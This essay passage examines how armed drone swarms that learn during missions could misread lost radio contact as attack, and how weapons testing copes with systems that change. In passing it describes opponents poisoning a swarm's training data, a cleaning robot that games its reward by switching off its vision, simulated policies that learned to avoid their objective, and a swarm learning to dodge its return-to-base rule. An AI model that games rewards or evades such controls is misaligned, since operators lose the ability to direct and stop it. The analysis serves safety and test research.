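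From then on the unit stops at every silence. Carrying on would have been just as safe behind the hill, but the unit no longer tries it, so the 0.7 from the ambush doesn't change. Every harmless silence reinforces stopping, because the unit stops and nothing bad happens. The software does all this without any variable for "attack" or "threat".

A reward for finishing the search could break this pattern by discouraging unnecessary stops, and real training normally includes such a reward. *UC-PSRO*, for example, also rewards progress towards the objective. The kind of experiment that Cybenko and Hallman propose, in which some units carry on anyway, could also break the pattern.

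### An opponent's influence on the data

An opponent who can destroy units or cut their links partly controls which examples the swarm learns from. In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts a model's training data, which usually requires a way to get false examples into a dataset. But a swarm that learns from its losses trains on whatever happens to it, so an opponent can affect its training data without access to its computers.

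An enemy's behaviour can make a swarm too quick or too slow to treat silence as an attack, whether or not the enemy intends it. If an enemy fights in a particular way in one valley for ordinary military reasons, the swarm will still learn that pattern and apply it in the next valley. Cybenko and Hallman assume that opponents are as capable, agile and informed as the swarm, and such an opponent would probably realise that its actions were training the swarm.

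An opponent can also hide the reason a link has degraded. In the simulation by Ba and colleagues, a jammer can set its power so that the link degrades exactly as it would with an innocent drone nearby. Bayes' rule then leaves the defender's belief about the cause at its starting value, 0.35 in the standard settings. If the defender's software then guessed a label and trained on it, it would be learning from its own prior.

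Learning jammers have the same weakness. *Agent-Based Anti-Jamming Techniques for UAV Communications in Adversarial Environments* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2025), a survey, lists deception among the defences against them. A transmitter can deliberately act suboptimally to mislead the model that a jammer uses to predict it. Causing a specific mistake in a swarm would probably be much harder than making its estimates generally worse, since an opponent would not normally know how the software groups events or how fast it forgets them.

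### Telling jamming from other causes

Jamming is a useful test case for whether a swarm could tell why contact was lost, because researchers have measured how well software can recognise it. They usually report recall, the share of jammed samples that the detector catches, and precision, the share of its alarms that are correct.

In *O-RAN-Native Jamming Detection Under Network Heterogeneity*, Gopal, Cintrón and Rouil (2026) of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology compared jamming detectors on about 25 hours of recordings they made of a 5G mobile network. The eight recordings varied in the number of devices and the pattern of jamming. Ten detectors were machine-learning models trained on labelled examples. Another used fixed statistical checks and could start without labels, which new deployments usually lack.

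The hardest recording contained bursts of jamming lasting 10 to 30 seconds. The best conventional machine-learning model, trained on an earlier part of the same recording, caught only 29% of the jammed samples, although its alarms were essentially all correct. The best deep-learning model caught 47%. The statistical method caught 96% without training, and 90% of its alarms were correct. When the researchers instead trained the models on the seven other recordings, they caught 98% and 99%. But on the longest recording, which ran for 18 hours, both kinds of model did worse after training on the other seven, none of which represented its conditions well.

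On the hardest recording, the learned detectors missed attacks, whereas the swarm in the hills detects attacks that did not happen. Unfamiliar conditions can evidently cause either error, depending on how they differ from the earlier ones.

One of the statistical checks comes very close to treating silence as attack. It always flags jamming when a device reports no signal readings during an interval. Gopal and colleagues found that such gaps never occurred in normal operation on their network, so the check was highly precise there. Among hills, where units regularly drop out of range, the same check would raise a false alarm each time.

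Panitsas and colleagues tested their detector over the air in an 80-square-metre laboratory. It caught 90.3% of jammed samples and raised false alarms on 3.9% of normal ones, and 88.5% of its alarms were correct. But about a quarter of the samples in their data were jammed. If only 1% were, the same detector would raise about 9 correct alarms and 39 false ones in every 1,000 samples, so only about 19% of its alarms would be correct. The hills example had the same problem, though the cause there was more harmless silences rather than fewer attacks.

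The laboratory conditions were also favourable. The team worked late at night to avoid interference from other networks, and assumed that jamming would not stop the detector from collecting its measurements. In a swarm, jamming may cut off those measurements too. Yang and colleagues also write that a swarm's own radio interference is hard to tell from hostile jamming.

Both detectors test only for jamming. If they find none, the silent unit may be behind a ridge, out of power or destroyed. These measurements therefore cover only part of what a swarm would have to work out, and they come from ground networks.

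### When silence is good evidence

Silence often does come from enemy action, so the errors described so far don't mean that a swarm should ignore it. Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, recorded the flights of a Ukrainian drone team on which he served for six months in 2024 and 2025. Enemy electronic warfare caused 31% of sorties to fail (Jajcay, 2025, *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*). Unannounced jamming by the team's own side accounted for about 3%, and interference from other drones for at least 3%. Since 43% of sorties hit their target, enemy electronic warfare caused more than half of the failures. A swarm on that front that took a lost link as a sign of hostile action would have been right more often than wrong.

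The record covers one team that flew single drones by remote control over cheap, unencrypted radio links. Commanders sometimes ordered flights when enemy jammers were almost certainly on. Jamming a drone is also different from shooting at it, so even a correct inference of hostile action would not show whether the neighbouring units were in danger.

Losses elsewhere in the same war seem to have had different causes. In Censor.NET's *Fiber-optic cable breaks, manufacturing defects, and "friendly fire"*, a spokesman for Ukraine's Southern Defence Forces uses intercepted communications to describe Russian drone losses. Technical problems and manufacturing defects caused nearly one loss in four, a broken fibre-optic cable or dead battery one in five, and Russian fire one in six. These add up to about 60%, leaving at most 40% for Ukrainian action. The figures are one side's account of its enemy's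 failures, so they deserve some caution. But if they are roughly right, a swarm that had learned from losses like those of Jajcay's team would overestimate the share of these losses caused by the enemy.

Ignoring silence can also do harm. Gopal and colleagues judge that in military communications a missed attack can do more harm than a false alarm, so they prefer the detector with high recall even though it raises more false alarms. In the farmland example, a swarm that ignored all 125 silences would fail to respond to 80 attacks, while one that responded to all of them would raise 45 false alarms. In the hills, the number of unanswered attacks would be the same, but responding to every silence would raise 270 false alarms.

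## How the swarm's conduct changes

Once a swarm has learned to treat silence as a sign of attack, the danger to civilians, friendly forces and peace between states depends on how its units respond. There is no public record of such a swarm, so anyone assessing the danger has to reason from how the software works, with some help from simulations and research on animals and unarmed robots.

### From an estimate to an action

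A learned estimate can affect only the behaviour that designers have connected to it. In a simple design, each response has its own threshold. Suppose a unit changes course when its estimated probability of attack is at least 0.4, and abandons its search at 0.6 (the numbers are invented). If learning raises the estimate from 0.35 to 0.45, the unit starts changing course at every silence. A further rise to 0.55 has no visible effect, but another to 0.65 ends the search. Although the estimate rises by the same amount each time, an observer would see only two sudden changes. A neural network may have no separate estimate or threshold, and its behaviour may shift more gradually.

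Movement is the most obvious thing for a learned policy to control. A policy that associates lost contact with attack might steer the units away from where contact was lost, or towards it if training had rewarded finding the cause of losses. Either way, the units would fly over ground that the mission's planners had not chosen. If the planned route avoided a village, the detour could bring armed aircraft over it. Friendly troops who expect the swarm from the west may shoot at drones arriving from the north. Near a border, a detour of a few kilometres could look like an incursion, and the neighbouring government would not know that the swarm had changed course because a hill blocked one drone's signal.

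Changes in spacing can split a swarm. Shefi, Ayali and Kaminka (2025), in *Bugs with Features*, simulated 40 small ground robots that followed fixed rules and used vision to keep a set distance from their neighbours. Each robot occasionally paused to watch its neighbours and classified any that stayed still as faulty, so two healthy robots that paused at the same moment could classify each other as faulty. When the robots avoided every neighbour classified as faulty, the swarm split into groups heading in different directions.

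The swarm did much better when each robot avoided a suspect neighbour only half the time, at random, and otherwise treated it as healthy. With eight of the 40 robots broken, the others kept a common heading almost as well as robots that never misjudged a neighbour. Halving the strength of the response instead of its frequency did not help.

Shefi and colleagues' robots were unarmed and did not learn, but an armed swarm could split for the same reason, and each group would still be armed. A small group may lack the camera angles it needs to tell a bus from a troop carrier. It may also stray into airspace that friendly pilots believe is clear. An opponent who sees armed drones approaching from two sides may mistake an accidental split for a planned attack.

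A unit can also respond to losses by transmitting less, since radio signals can reveal its position. It can still receive an order to call off an attack because civilians have arrived, but nobody can tell whether the order arrived, and the unit no longer relays it to units further away. Friendly air defences lose the position reports they use to identify the unit. During a ceasefire, a government that could not confirm its swarm had stopped might appear to have chosen to keep fighting. Commanders sometimes want radio silence too. UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute, points out that a commander may value surprise more than an operator's ability to monitor a weapon and shut it down.

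When a unit goes silent, the others may divide up its work. They can do this without learning in flight. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-UAV Data Harvesting Under Variable Team Sizes*, simulated drones that had trained in teams of different sizes maintained their performance after losing members mid-task. Adding more failures to the training did not consistently improve performance.

The missing drones in that simulation were permanently lost, but a drone that is out of contact behind a ridge may still be carrying out its task when a neighbour takes over that task. Two weapons could then go to one target, and the second could arrive when rescuers are already there. The opponent may read the second strike as deliberate escalation, although the commander ordered only one. The neighbour has also left its own sector, where troops may be relying on it for warning.

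The most serious change would be in the choice or priority of targets. This can happen directly only if the design lets the learned estimate affect the ranking. If a scoring formula like the one in Scaleout's test flight also included the probability of attack, a van parked near the place where a drone lost contact could move up the ranking as the suspected attacker. The van might belong to a farmer, or it might carry a jammer from the swarm's own side, since friendly jamming also cuts off contact with drones.

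UNIDIR says that failures of autonomous weapons could cause deaths among friendly forces, civilian casualties and unintended escalation. It gives the example of a group of machines that starts keeping everyone, including its own side, out of an area. Keeping target choice out of the learned policy reduces the danger but does not remove it, because a drone can only choose among the objects its camera sees, and these depend on where the policy has steered it.

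### How averaging spreads a lesson

Federated learning can pass a wrong lesson to units that have never lost a neighbour. In an invented example, ten units each estimate the probability that a silence means an attack. One unit has trained on 60 examples, most of them from a single ambush, and its estimate is 0.9. The other nine have ten examples each and estimates of 0.2. The usual average, weighted by number of examples, is:

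(60 × 0.9 + 90 × 0.2) / 150 = 72/150 = 0.48

The ambushed unit is one of ten but holds 40% of the examples, so it has 40% of the influence. The other nine more than double their estimates without observing anything new. Weighting every unit equally would have given a result of 0.27.

The threshold determines whether the false alarm also spreads. If units respond at 0.4, only the ambushed unit would have reacted to a silence before the averaging, but all ten react after it. If they respond at 0.5, the averaging stops even the ambushed unit from reacting. This lack of response would be good if the ambush was a rare event, but bad if it was the start of a campaign against the swarm.

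With neural networks, the aggregator averages parameters, not estimates. The merged network may not behave like the average of the original networks, so a merger's effect on conduct is harder to predict than in this calculation.

### Federated learning against denial-of-service attacks

Zhou, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Static to Adaptive Defense*, used federated learning to train policies for a simulated drone swarm under denial-of-service attacks, which overload or block a system so that it can't do its work. Five unarmed drones patrolled a circle around a ground station, and one of them, the leader, relayed the station's commands to the rest. The attacker either flooded one drone with requests or jammed one radio link.

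Each drone could respond by switching the swarm to a new leader, routing messages through a different drone, or moving the swarm to another frequency. Its reward rose when it was connected and in formation, and fell with each defensive action and each effective attack. The drones trained for 2,000 simulated missions. After every 20, they sent their parameters to a central aggregator, which gave more weight to drones with higher recent rewards.

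The researchers then compared the result with four other methods. Their drones did worst against a "greedy" attacker that jammed whichever link would disrupt the swarm most, but an average of 93.7% still stayed connected, compared with 79.1% for the best rival method. When the same attacker flooded drones instead of jamming links, one rival did slightly better, at 100% against 99.96%. Zhou and colleagues' swarm recovered from those floods in about a second, while the slowest rival took 18.7 seconds. The advantage was much smaller against attackers that kept to one target or chose at random, because most of the methods handled those well.

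Weighting by reward changes which lessons spread. In the ten-unit example, suppose the ambushed unit had earned a reward of 10 and each of the others 30. Its weight in the average would be 10/280, and the shared estimate would be 0.225 instead of 0.48. The ambushed unit would have hardly any influence, even if it was right. A unit that stopped at every silence and always survived could have a lot of influence if survival earned a high reward.

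Zhou and colleagues count it as an advantage that their drones don't need to detect an attack before responding. The policy reacts to a lost connection whatever the cause, and the performance measure treats any disconnected drone as a failure of the defence. Ignoring the cause does little harm when the response is a change of frequency. The reward is harder to reproduce outside a simulation, because its penalty for effective attacks needs reliable labels for those attacks. The parameter updates described in the paper take place during training, before the tests, although the paper describes the drones as adapting in real time.

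### Different versions in separated groups

Averaging can keep units alike only while they can communicate. *Biomimetic Algorithms for Coordinated Motion* (2015) reports an experiment with six robots and a hand-steered seventh that acted as a predator. When the swarm came close to the predator, each robot began communicating only with its nearest neighbour. The predator moved slowly through the swarm, and the robots split into two groups with no link between them.

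Suppose the ten units in the example split in half before they average their estimates. The ambushed unit and four others reach a shared estimate of (60 × 0.9 + 40 × 0.2) / 100 = 0.62, while the other five stay at 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, only the ambushed unit's group responds to silences, and it responds to every one. If the swarm had stayed together, its estimate would have been 0.48 and no unit would have responded, so the split causes the false alarms in this case.

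If the groups met again with no new examples, a weighted average would bring everyone to 0.48. But both groups would probably have gone on learning. Suppose each encounters ten harmless silences it can't explain and labels them with its best guess. The ambushed group would count all ten as attacks, raising its estimate to 0.65, while the other group would count none, lowering its estimate to 0.17. Troops working with both groups would then see them react differently to the same event.

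A learned policy can help separated groups rejoin. *Zero-Shot Scalable Resilience in UAV Swarms* (2026) describes one that moves the surviving drones to reconnect a damaged network, with success rates close to 100% in training and validation. The groups would still need a rule for reconciling their models after reconnecting.

Some designs produce different versions of the model even when every link works. In Zhou and colleagues' system, the aggregator averages only the layers of the network that the drones share. The output layers, which turn the network's internal calculations into a choice of action, stay on each drone. After each round of averaging, every drone also trains its whole model on its own recent experience. This is meant to suit each drone to its role, and each of the five drones ends up with a different model.

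### When silence causes silence

A unit that transmits less when a neighbour goes silent becomes a silent neighbour itself, so one lost message can set off a chain of alarms.

In a small invented model, the chain dies out if each silence causes fewer than one more on average. Each silent unit has four neighbours, and each neighbour has a 30% chance of becoming alarmed and going silent too. One silence then causes 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 more on average, followed by 1.44 and 1.73, and the numbers keep growing. If the chance is 20%, one silence causes 0.8 more on average, followed by 0.64 and 0.51. The average total, including the original silence, is 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5.

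If each of four neighbours has a 25% chance of reacting to a silence, each silence causes one more on average. Above 25%, the chain can spread without limit, though it often doesn't. At 30%, there is a 24% chance (0.7⁴) that none of the four neighbours reacts to the original silence, and about 60% of chains eventually die out.

If learning raised a unit's chance of reacting to a silence from 20% to 30%, a test of that unit alone might barely show the difference, since it would still ignore most silences. But in the swarm, alarms that previously always died out would be able to reach every unit. Federated averaging could make this change in all the units at once.

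The model assumes that every silent unit has four neighbours still transmitting, that each neighbour reacts independently with a fixed probability, and that no silent unit resumes contact. A swarm of twelve would soon run out of neighbours still transmitting, which would slow the chain. Units that react more strongly to several silences than to one would speed it up. The chain could stop if a silent unit started transmitting again or a camera showed it flying normally.

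Similar chains occur in schools of fish, where one startled fish can startle others. Poel, Daniels and colleagues (2021), in *Subcritical escape waves in schooling fish*, analysed experiments on schools of 40 young golden shiners. In calm conditions most startles stayed local. After the experimenters sprayed a chemical alarm signal on the water, startles spread further, though not far enough to cross the dividing line between chains that die out and chains that keep growing. The fish had also moved closer together, from about 1.2 body lengths apart to about 0.7. Greater jumpiness in individual fish could not explain the wider spread without this closer spacing.

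Poel and colleagues suggest that staying below the line is a compromise. A school near the line is very sensitive to both real and false threats, and the best position depends on how dangerous and noisy the surroundings are. A drone swarm that closed up after a loss might likewise become more prone to chain reactions, even if no unit's parameters had changed. The comparison is loose because a drone in this scenario reacts to a missing message rather than to a movement it sees, as a fish does.

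The four-neighbour model leaves out the direction of movement, which also affects how alarm spreads. *Escape cascades as a behavioral contagion process with adaptive network dynamics* (2024) modelled moving groups and found that alarm spread furthest when the first individual to startle moved towards the centre of the group.

Learning can also make a group calmer. *Collective defense of honeybee colonies* (2020) models bees that learn how readily to sting when they smell the colony's alarm pheromone. The simulated bees learned with false alarms in none, 30% or 60% of trials. The more false alarms there were, the less likely they became to sting when there was little pheromone. A swarm that learned from its false alarms might similarly bring its 30% back below 25%. But it would need to know which alarms were false, and a chain of silences cuts off the messages that could provide this information.

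### Jiang's simulation of lost links

Even a frozen policy can behave very differently when communication fails. In *UC-PSRO*, published in August 2026, Phillip Jiang simulated a swarm of 25 units that succeeded if at least 30% of them were alive and near the objective at the same time. Jiang trained each type of policy five times with different random seeds, then tested the policies while the simulator randomly cut between 0 and 75% of otherwise working radio links (communication dropout).

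The best learned policies had trained with gradually increasing dropout. They succeeded in 35% of missions when the simulator cut no links and in 62% when it cut 75% of them. Results varied greatly between seeds, with standard deviations of 31 and 27 percentage points, so the two sets of results overlap heavily. A second set of five seeds also showed a rise, from 71% to 89%, which supports the finding that the policies did better with fewer links. But changing only the seeds had doubled the success rate with no links cut, so none of these percentages reliably measures how well the method works.

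Jiang suggests that policies trained with dropout may have learned to rely less on teammates and to head more decisively for the objective, but the study did not test this. Policies trained without dropout improved less, from 27% to 35%.

A controller with fixed rules, which steered towards the objective while keeping away from threats and other units, succeeded in every mission at every dropout rate. Jiang notes that it knew where the objective was and always headed for it, and treats it as a reference point rather than a competing method. Still, in this scenario learning did not improve mission success over a rule that an engineer could write.

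All the learned models were frozen during the tests, so a unit behaved differently at 75% dropout only because its inputs had changed. The study therefore shows how much a learned policy can depend on connectivity, but not what would happen if the policy kept learning during the mission.

Jiang also describes an early version of the reward that failed during development. It penalised units for being within the enemy's detection range, even when they were outside its weapons range. The enemy was defending the objective, so units lost points for approaching it, and nothing rewarded them for finishing the mission. Every learned policy stayed at a safe distance until time ran out, and longer training did not change this.

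The policies began to succeed after Jiang limited the penalty to weapon range, gave the units the objective's location and gave them partial credit for reaching it. Jiang also cut the share of units that had to arrive together from 50% to 30%. A swarm that learned in flight to avoid places where neighbouring units had stopped transmitting could fall into the same pattern, with armed units circling indefinitely near people who would not know why.

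### The debate over unforeseen group behaviour

Michael Klare, a retired professor of peace and security studies, warns in *Will AI Weapons of War Start Communicating with Each Other?* that armed machines able to communicate may jointly arrive at tactics that nobody programmed, which computer scientists call emergent behaviour. He imagines swarms that destroy civilian infrastructure or the communications of nuclear forces, ignore a rule to return to base, or fire on their own side. He accepts that people would set the objective, such as destroying the radars in a certain area, but worries that the swarm would choose how to achieve it.

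Some legal writers hold that learning changes only the means a swarm uses. If they are right, a swarm sent to destroy radars may learn better ways of reaching them, but it cannot acquire a new purpose. Klare's term "group-mind" would then be a misleading name for software that adjusts numbers to raise a score.

This is a good answer to Klare's most dramatic possibilities, such as swarms that appoint themselves international peacekeepers, and he gives no example of a swarm doing any of the things he fears. It is a weaker answer to the scenario in which a swarm comes to treat silence as an attack, because the swarm could do so without adopting a new goal. A goal of destroying radars doesn't specify which villages to fly over, when to stop transmitting or what to treat as a threat.

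Jiang's early policies also had a fixed reward, and they learned to avoid the objective. UNIDIR says that autonomous systems usually pursue goals that people have specified, but may set their own intermediate goals. It repeats a well-known example from AI safety research, in which a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess switches off its own vision.

The actions available to the policy limit what it can learn to do more firmly than its goal does. Zhou and colleagues' drones could only change leader, route or frequency, so no amount of training would have enabled them to attack anything. Klare's worry about the return rule also depends on which actions the policy controls. If the rule is in separate code that learning can't change, the policy might still learn to avoid the conditions that trigger it. If returning is one of the actions the policy chooses between, learning can make it rarer.

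Klare's warning is strongest for encounters between swarms, because limits on one swarm do not control what happens when it meets another. He cites the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which warned in 2021 that untested interactions between autonomous weapons could escalate a conflict. UNIDIR compares such interactions to flash crashes, in which automated trading programs react to each other and prices collapse before anyone can step in. Two opposing swarms could each be allowed to respond to an attack but not to start one. If one of them misclassified a crashed drone as a loss to enemy fire, its response would be a real attack on the other, which would then be allowed to respond.

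## What tests before deployment can and cannot show

Before a swarm enters service, testers can measure how often it mistakes a harmless break in communication for an attack. That result describes the software they tested, but a swarm that learns during missions may later run different software, so testers also need evidence about how it learns.

### What a weapons test establishes

*Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020) is a study from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that advises the US government. It breaks a weapons test into four steps. Testers identify the weapon's tasks, choose outcomes they can measure, and list the conditions likely to affect those outcomes. They then pick particular combinations of conditions to test, called test points, so that they can infer how the weapon will perform in combinations they did not try. The study concludes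 that artificial intelligence does not change the four steps but affects how well the standard techniques for each step work.

If an artillery gun is accurate at 5 kilometres and at 15, testers can assume it is accurate at 10, because the physics does not change suddenly in between. An aircraft's behaviour does change suddenly near the speed of sound, but engineers know this and can run extra tests there. The results of such tests apply to a fixed configuration, meaning the exact hardware and software tested, under stated conditions.

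A commander who relies on this statement assumes that the weapon in the field matches the one tested and that field conditions resemble test conditions. The calculations behind it are usually valid only if one trial does not affect the next and a small change in conditions has a small effect.

Machine learning can break the assumption that small changes in input cause only small changes in behavior, even when the model is frozen. According to the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), a trained model may respond very differently to two nearly identical inputs. Its failures may be scattered across the whole range of conditions, and usually no theory predicts where. Standard test designs therefore tend to make such a system look more predictable than it is.

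Online learning also undermines the other assumptions. After an update, the swarm is no longer running the version that was tested. The relevant conditions now include the swarm's past, because a swarm that has recently lost three units may respond differently to the same ridge in the same weather.

An adaptive system may learn from the test itself, as Figueiredo, Cook and Biggs point out in *The Test and Evaluation of Intelligent Autonomous Systems (IAS)*, a 2019 conference paper from the British test-range operator QinetiQ. Repeating the test could then give a different result every time.

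Testers can keep learning from carrying over between trials by saving the swarm's starting version and restoring it before each one. This makes the trials comparable, but they show only how the swarm behaves with one flight's worth of learning. If testers instead let the learning build up over many flights, they see later versions but test each only once.

### How many trials a low failure rate needs

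Suppose that each trial fails with probability p and that the trials are independent. The probability of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians set this probability at 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials would be less than 5%. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

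To support a claim that the swarm fails at most once in 10,000 trials, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure. At one hour each, that is almost three and a half years of continuous flying. With one failure in n trials, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/n, so testers would need about 47,000 trials. Sixty flights would already be expensive, and even without a failure they would support only a claim that the failure rate is below about 5%.

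Counting each unit's flight as a separate trial can overstate the evidence from swarm tests. Twelve units that fly 2,500 missions together produce 30,000 unit flights. But if the units share updates, one wrong lesson can affect all twelve in the same mission, so their flights are not independent. In the worst case, the testers have only 2,500 independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/2,500, or about 1 in 830.

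These trials measure only the version that testers ran. A swarm that starts out failing in 1 mission in 10,000 may fail in 1 in 50 after it adapts to an ambush, and 30,000 failure-free trials without an ambush would not show anything about that later version. The arithmetic can apply to a learning swarm only if each trial includes the learning and the trials contain the same mix of events as real missions.

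### A million learning histories

Suppose a swarm loses contact with a unit on twenty occasions, and its software labels each loss as an attack or not. The labels can form 2^20, or 1,048,576, different sequences, and each sequence is a different learning history. Testers who flew one history an hour, day and night, would need about 120 years to try them all. A simulator that ran one history a second would need about 12 days for twenty losses, but about 35,000 years for forty.

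Counting histories overstates the difficulty if many of them lead to the same behaviour. With the simple tally described earlier, which starts with two attacks in ten losses, the order of events does not affect the final estimate. After twenty more losses, the estimate is (2 + k)/30, where k is the number labelled as attacks, so the million histories lead to only 21 possible estimates. If units respond to silence only when the estimate is at least 0.5, which requires k to be at least 13, testers have just two behaviours to examine.

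Other learning rules give more weight to recent events. Suppose the software moves its estimate halfway towards 1 after each attack and halfway towards 0 after each harmless loss, again starting from 0.2. Each of the million histories now produces a different estimate. But the response still depends only on the latest label, because an attack always takes the estimate to at least 0.5 and a harmless loss always takes it below 0.5.

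| Twenty losses, in order | Estimate from the tally | Estimate from the halfway rule |
|---|---|---|
| 13 attacks, then 7 harmless | 0.50 (responds) | 0.01 (does not respond) |
| 7 harmless, then 13 attacks | 0.50 (responds) | 0.9999 (responds) |
| 19 harmless, then 1 attack | 0.10 (does not respond) | just over 0.50 (responds) |

Testers who know the rule can cover both behaviours with a few well-chosen histories, but testers who don't know it cannot tell which histories lead to the same behaviour. Porter and colleagues similarly argue that testers of a "black box" system, whose inner workings they cannot see, cannot draw conclusions about situations they have not tried.

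To rely on such a grouping, a developer would have to show that all the histories in a group lead to the same behaviour in every situation the swarm might meet. The developer can show this for the tally with one line of arithmetic, but a neural network with millions of parameters may have no simple summary like k, and even two networks with almost identical parameters may respond differently to some inputs.

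The developer would also have to show that swarms in the same group continue to behave alike as they learn more. A swarm with a record of 2 attacks in 10 losses and one with 200 in 1,000 would both have an estimate of 0.2 and behave identically in a test. After six more losses labelled as attacks, the first swarm's estimate would be 8/16, or 0.5, while the second's would be 206/1,006, still about 0.2. A test can reveal this difference only if the swarms keep learning during it.

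Real histories contain more than two labels. If the software can also label a loss "unknown", twenty losses allow 3^20 sequences, or about 3.5 billion. Each loss also has a time and a place, and different units may record it differently. The swarm's own reactions also affect what it observes later. If it turns away from a valley after an ambush, it will not observe the harmless silences there that could have corrected its estimate.

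### From simulation to flight

Tens of thousands of live flights are impractical, so most of the statistical evidence about a swarm would have to come from simulation. Thirty thousand simulated runs without a failure put an upper bound only on the failure rate in the simulator. If the simulator doesn't model ridges that block radio, more runs will not show how the swarm behaves behind one.

The Department of Defense guidebook lists features that a simulation needs, including realistic sensor inputs, accurate timing and the randomness of the real environment. Timing is especially important for a swarm that reacts to overdue messages, since a small error in simulated delays could change which messages the units treat as overdue. According to the guidebook, simulations are "not yet ready" for testing AI systems in realistic missions. Even those that the department has validated for conventional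 weapons would probably need validating again.

Learning in simulation can also be too easy, because a simulator can label every silence correctly. A test with perfect labels would miss most of the labelling errors that lead a swarm to overestimate attacks. Testers could add wrong and missing labels, but they would need some idea of how often these occur in combat. The guidebook describes a related problem, in which a system trained on unrealistic data is poor but looks effective because the test data are unrealistic in the same way.

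An autonomous fighter program developed by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, shows how results in simulation and in flight can differ. Josh Wallin, a researcher at the Washington think tank CNAS, described the tests in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*. In simulated dogfights, the program easily beat a human pilot and excited its developers with behaviours they had not seen before. DARPA then put the program in a real aircraft with an experienced test pilot on board, who could switch it off and take control. Many of the new behaviours made the pilots switch it off and end the test.

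Wallin concludes that developers should involve the people who will use a system much earlier. His account is second-hand and does not say which manoeuvres alarmed the pilots or whether they would have been dangerous. The pilots may have stopped a real hazard or distrusted a sound manoeuvre because no human would fly it. Either way, the developers got little flight data on the behaviours that most needed testing because the pilots ended the test.

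The same difficulty would arise in testing a swarm. If a safety officer on the ground stops the flight whenever the units scatter after losing contact, the officer will prevent an accident but will not learn whether the units would have regrouped. Testing loss of contact with the operator also requires a separate safety link, because the officer cannot stop the swarm over a link that has been cut for the test.

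Figueiredo and colleagues propose moving from simulation to flight in stages. Testers begin with everything simulated, then feed recordings or live data from real aircraft to the autonomous software while it runs on the ground. Next, the autonomous aircraft flies alone in real airspace while its crewed partners fly in simulators. The partners later fly real aircraft in a separate block of airspace, and testers reduce the separation as they gain confidence. At each stage, testers can compare the aircraft's behaviour with what was predicted in simulation and correct the simulation. With a learning system, they would also have to decide whether to keep what it learned at one stage or restore the starting version before the next.

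### Units that pass alone

A swarm can misbehave even if every unit in it has passed its own tests. In the earlier example of silence causing silence, alarms died out when each neighbour had a 20% chance of reacting and could spread without limit when the chance was 30%. Twenty trials of a single unit would barely distinguish these cases. A unit with a 20% chance would react four times on average and one with a 30% chance six times, but the 20% unit would still react six or more times in about one in five such tests.

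The guidebook recommends adding components one at a time and testing after each addition to catch emergent behaviour, because this makes the source of a problem easier to find. It also recommends free-play exercises, in which people and machines act without a fixed script, but reports that no ready-made measure of emergence exists. Porter and colleagues want both simulated and live tests for emergent behaviour, with a regular joint exercise in which different autonomous systems meet.

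Online learning multiplies the combinations to test. If a broken link means that each of twelve units could have either the old model or the new one, there are 2^12, or 4,096, ways to distribute the two versions. If the units are interchangeable, only the number running each version matters, which reduces this to 13 cases. But a unit that relays messages for the others is not interchangeable with one at the edge of the formation, so testers would have to treat at least some positions separately. A fixed safety component that can override the learned policy adds another interaction to test.

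Allied and enemy systems add more combinations. Wallin thinks that testing every combination is impractical and that some cases will always produce behaviour nobody anticipated. He adds that it is unclear who would handle such a case when people are further removed from control.

### Opponents outside the test

The 3/n bound assumes that conditions occur in the same proportions in trials as in real missions. An enemy can change those proportions. If one jamming pattern in 10,000 makes the swarm fail, testers who choose patterns at random will probably not see it in a few hundred flights. An enemy who discovers the pattern can use it every day, raising the failure rate above 1 in 10,000.

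The choice of test opponent can hide a weakness. Zhou and colleagues compared defences for simulated drones, and the defences looked much more alike against an attacker that chose targets at random than against a "greedy" one.

Red teams play the enemy and search for a weapon's weaknesses, but they work with the tactics and equipment they can imagine, and the real enemy may have others. Schmidt and Guertin (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma*, write that no test fully anticipates a clever opponent. They conclude that a weapon's design must allow quick changes when new behaviour appears in the field. This is a good argument for updating weapons, but every change also makes the earlier test results less relevant.

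Porter and colleagues propose that testers estimate how long an opponent needs to find a way to exploit the system, and how long the system's own side needs to respond. If the opponent needs two weeks and a corrected model takes three, the swarm will be exposed for part of each cycle. Learning in flight could shorten the response, but the opponent's actions would also shape what the swarm learns.

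### Official guidance on systems that change

The February 2025 guidebook comes from the Pentagon office for developmental testing, which takes place while engineers are still building a system. It says that systems can keep learning during operation and tells testers to account for performance that varies over time. When they rerun earlier tests on a changed system, they should check its worst behaviour as well as its average.

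A summary in the guidebook goes further, stating that continuous retraining and additional learning make fixed test configurations "a thing of the past". An evaluation must therefore also apply to versions that testers did not try. The guidebook treats this as a new class of problem and suggests that testers may need a wider range of evidence. This accurately describes the difficulty with a learning swarm, but the guidebook does not specify how many learning histories are enough.

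The guidebook is advice and may take time to become policy. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, an undated web page from the same office, says that formally approved policy is "not yet available" and refers readers to the guidebook in the meantime. In February 2025 the department was preparing a separate guidebook on testing autonomous systems.

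A different Pentagon office oversees operational testing, in which a system faces realistic missions. By 2023 it planned to develop new tests for weapons "built to change over time", and it had sponsored research on the subject at ten organisations. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation* (2023) reports on the first year of this research. The researchers developed recommendations for checking training data and for evaluating a system throughout its use. They also studied how to test a system when testers know little or nothing about its algorithms, the case in which learning histories would be hardest to group.

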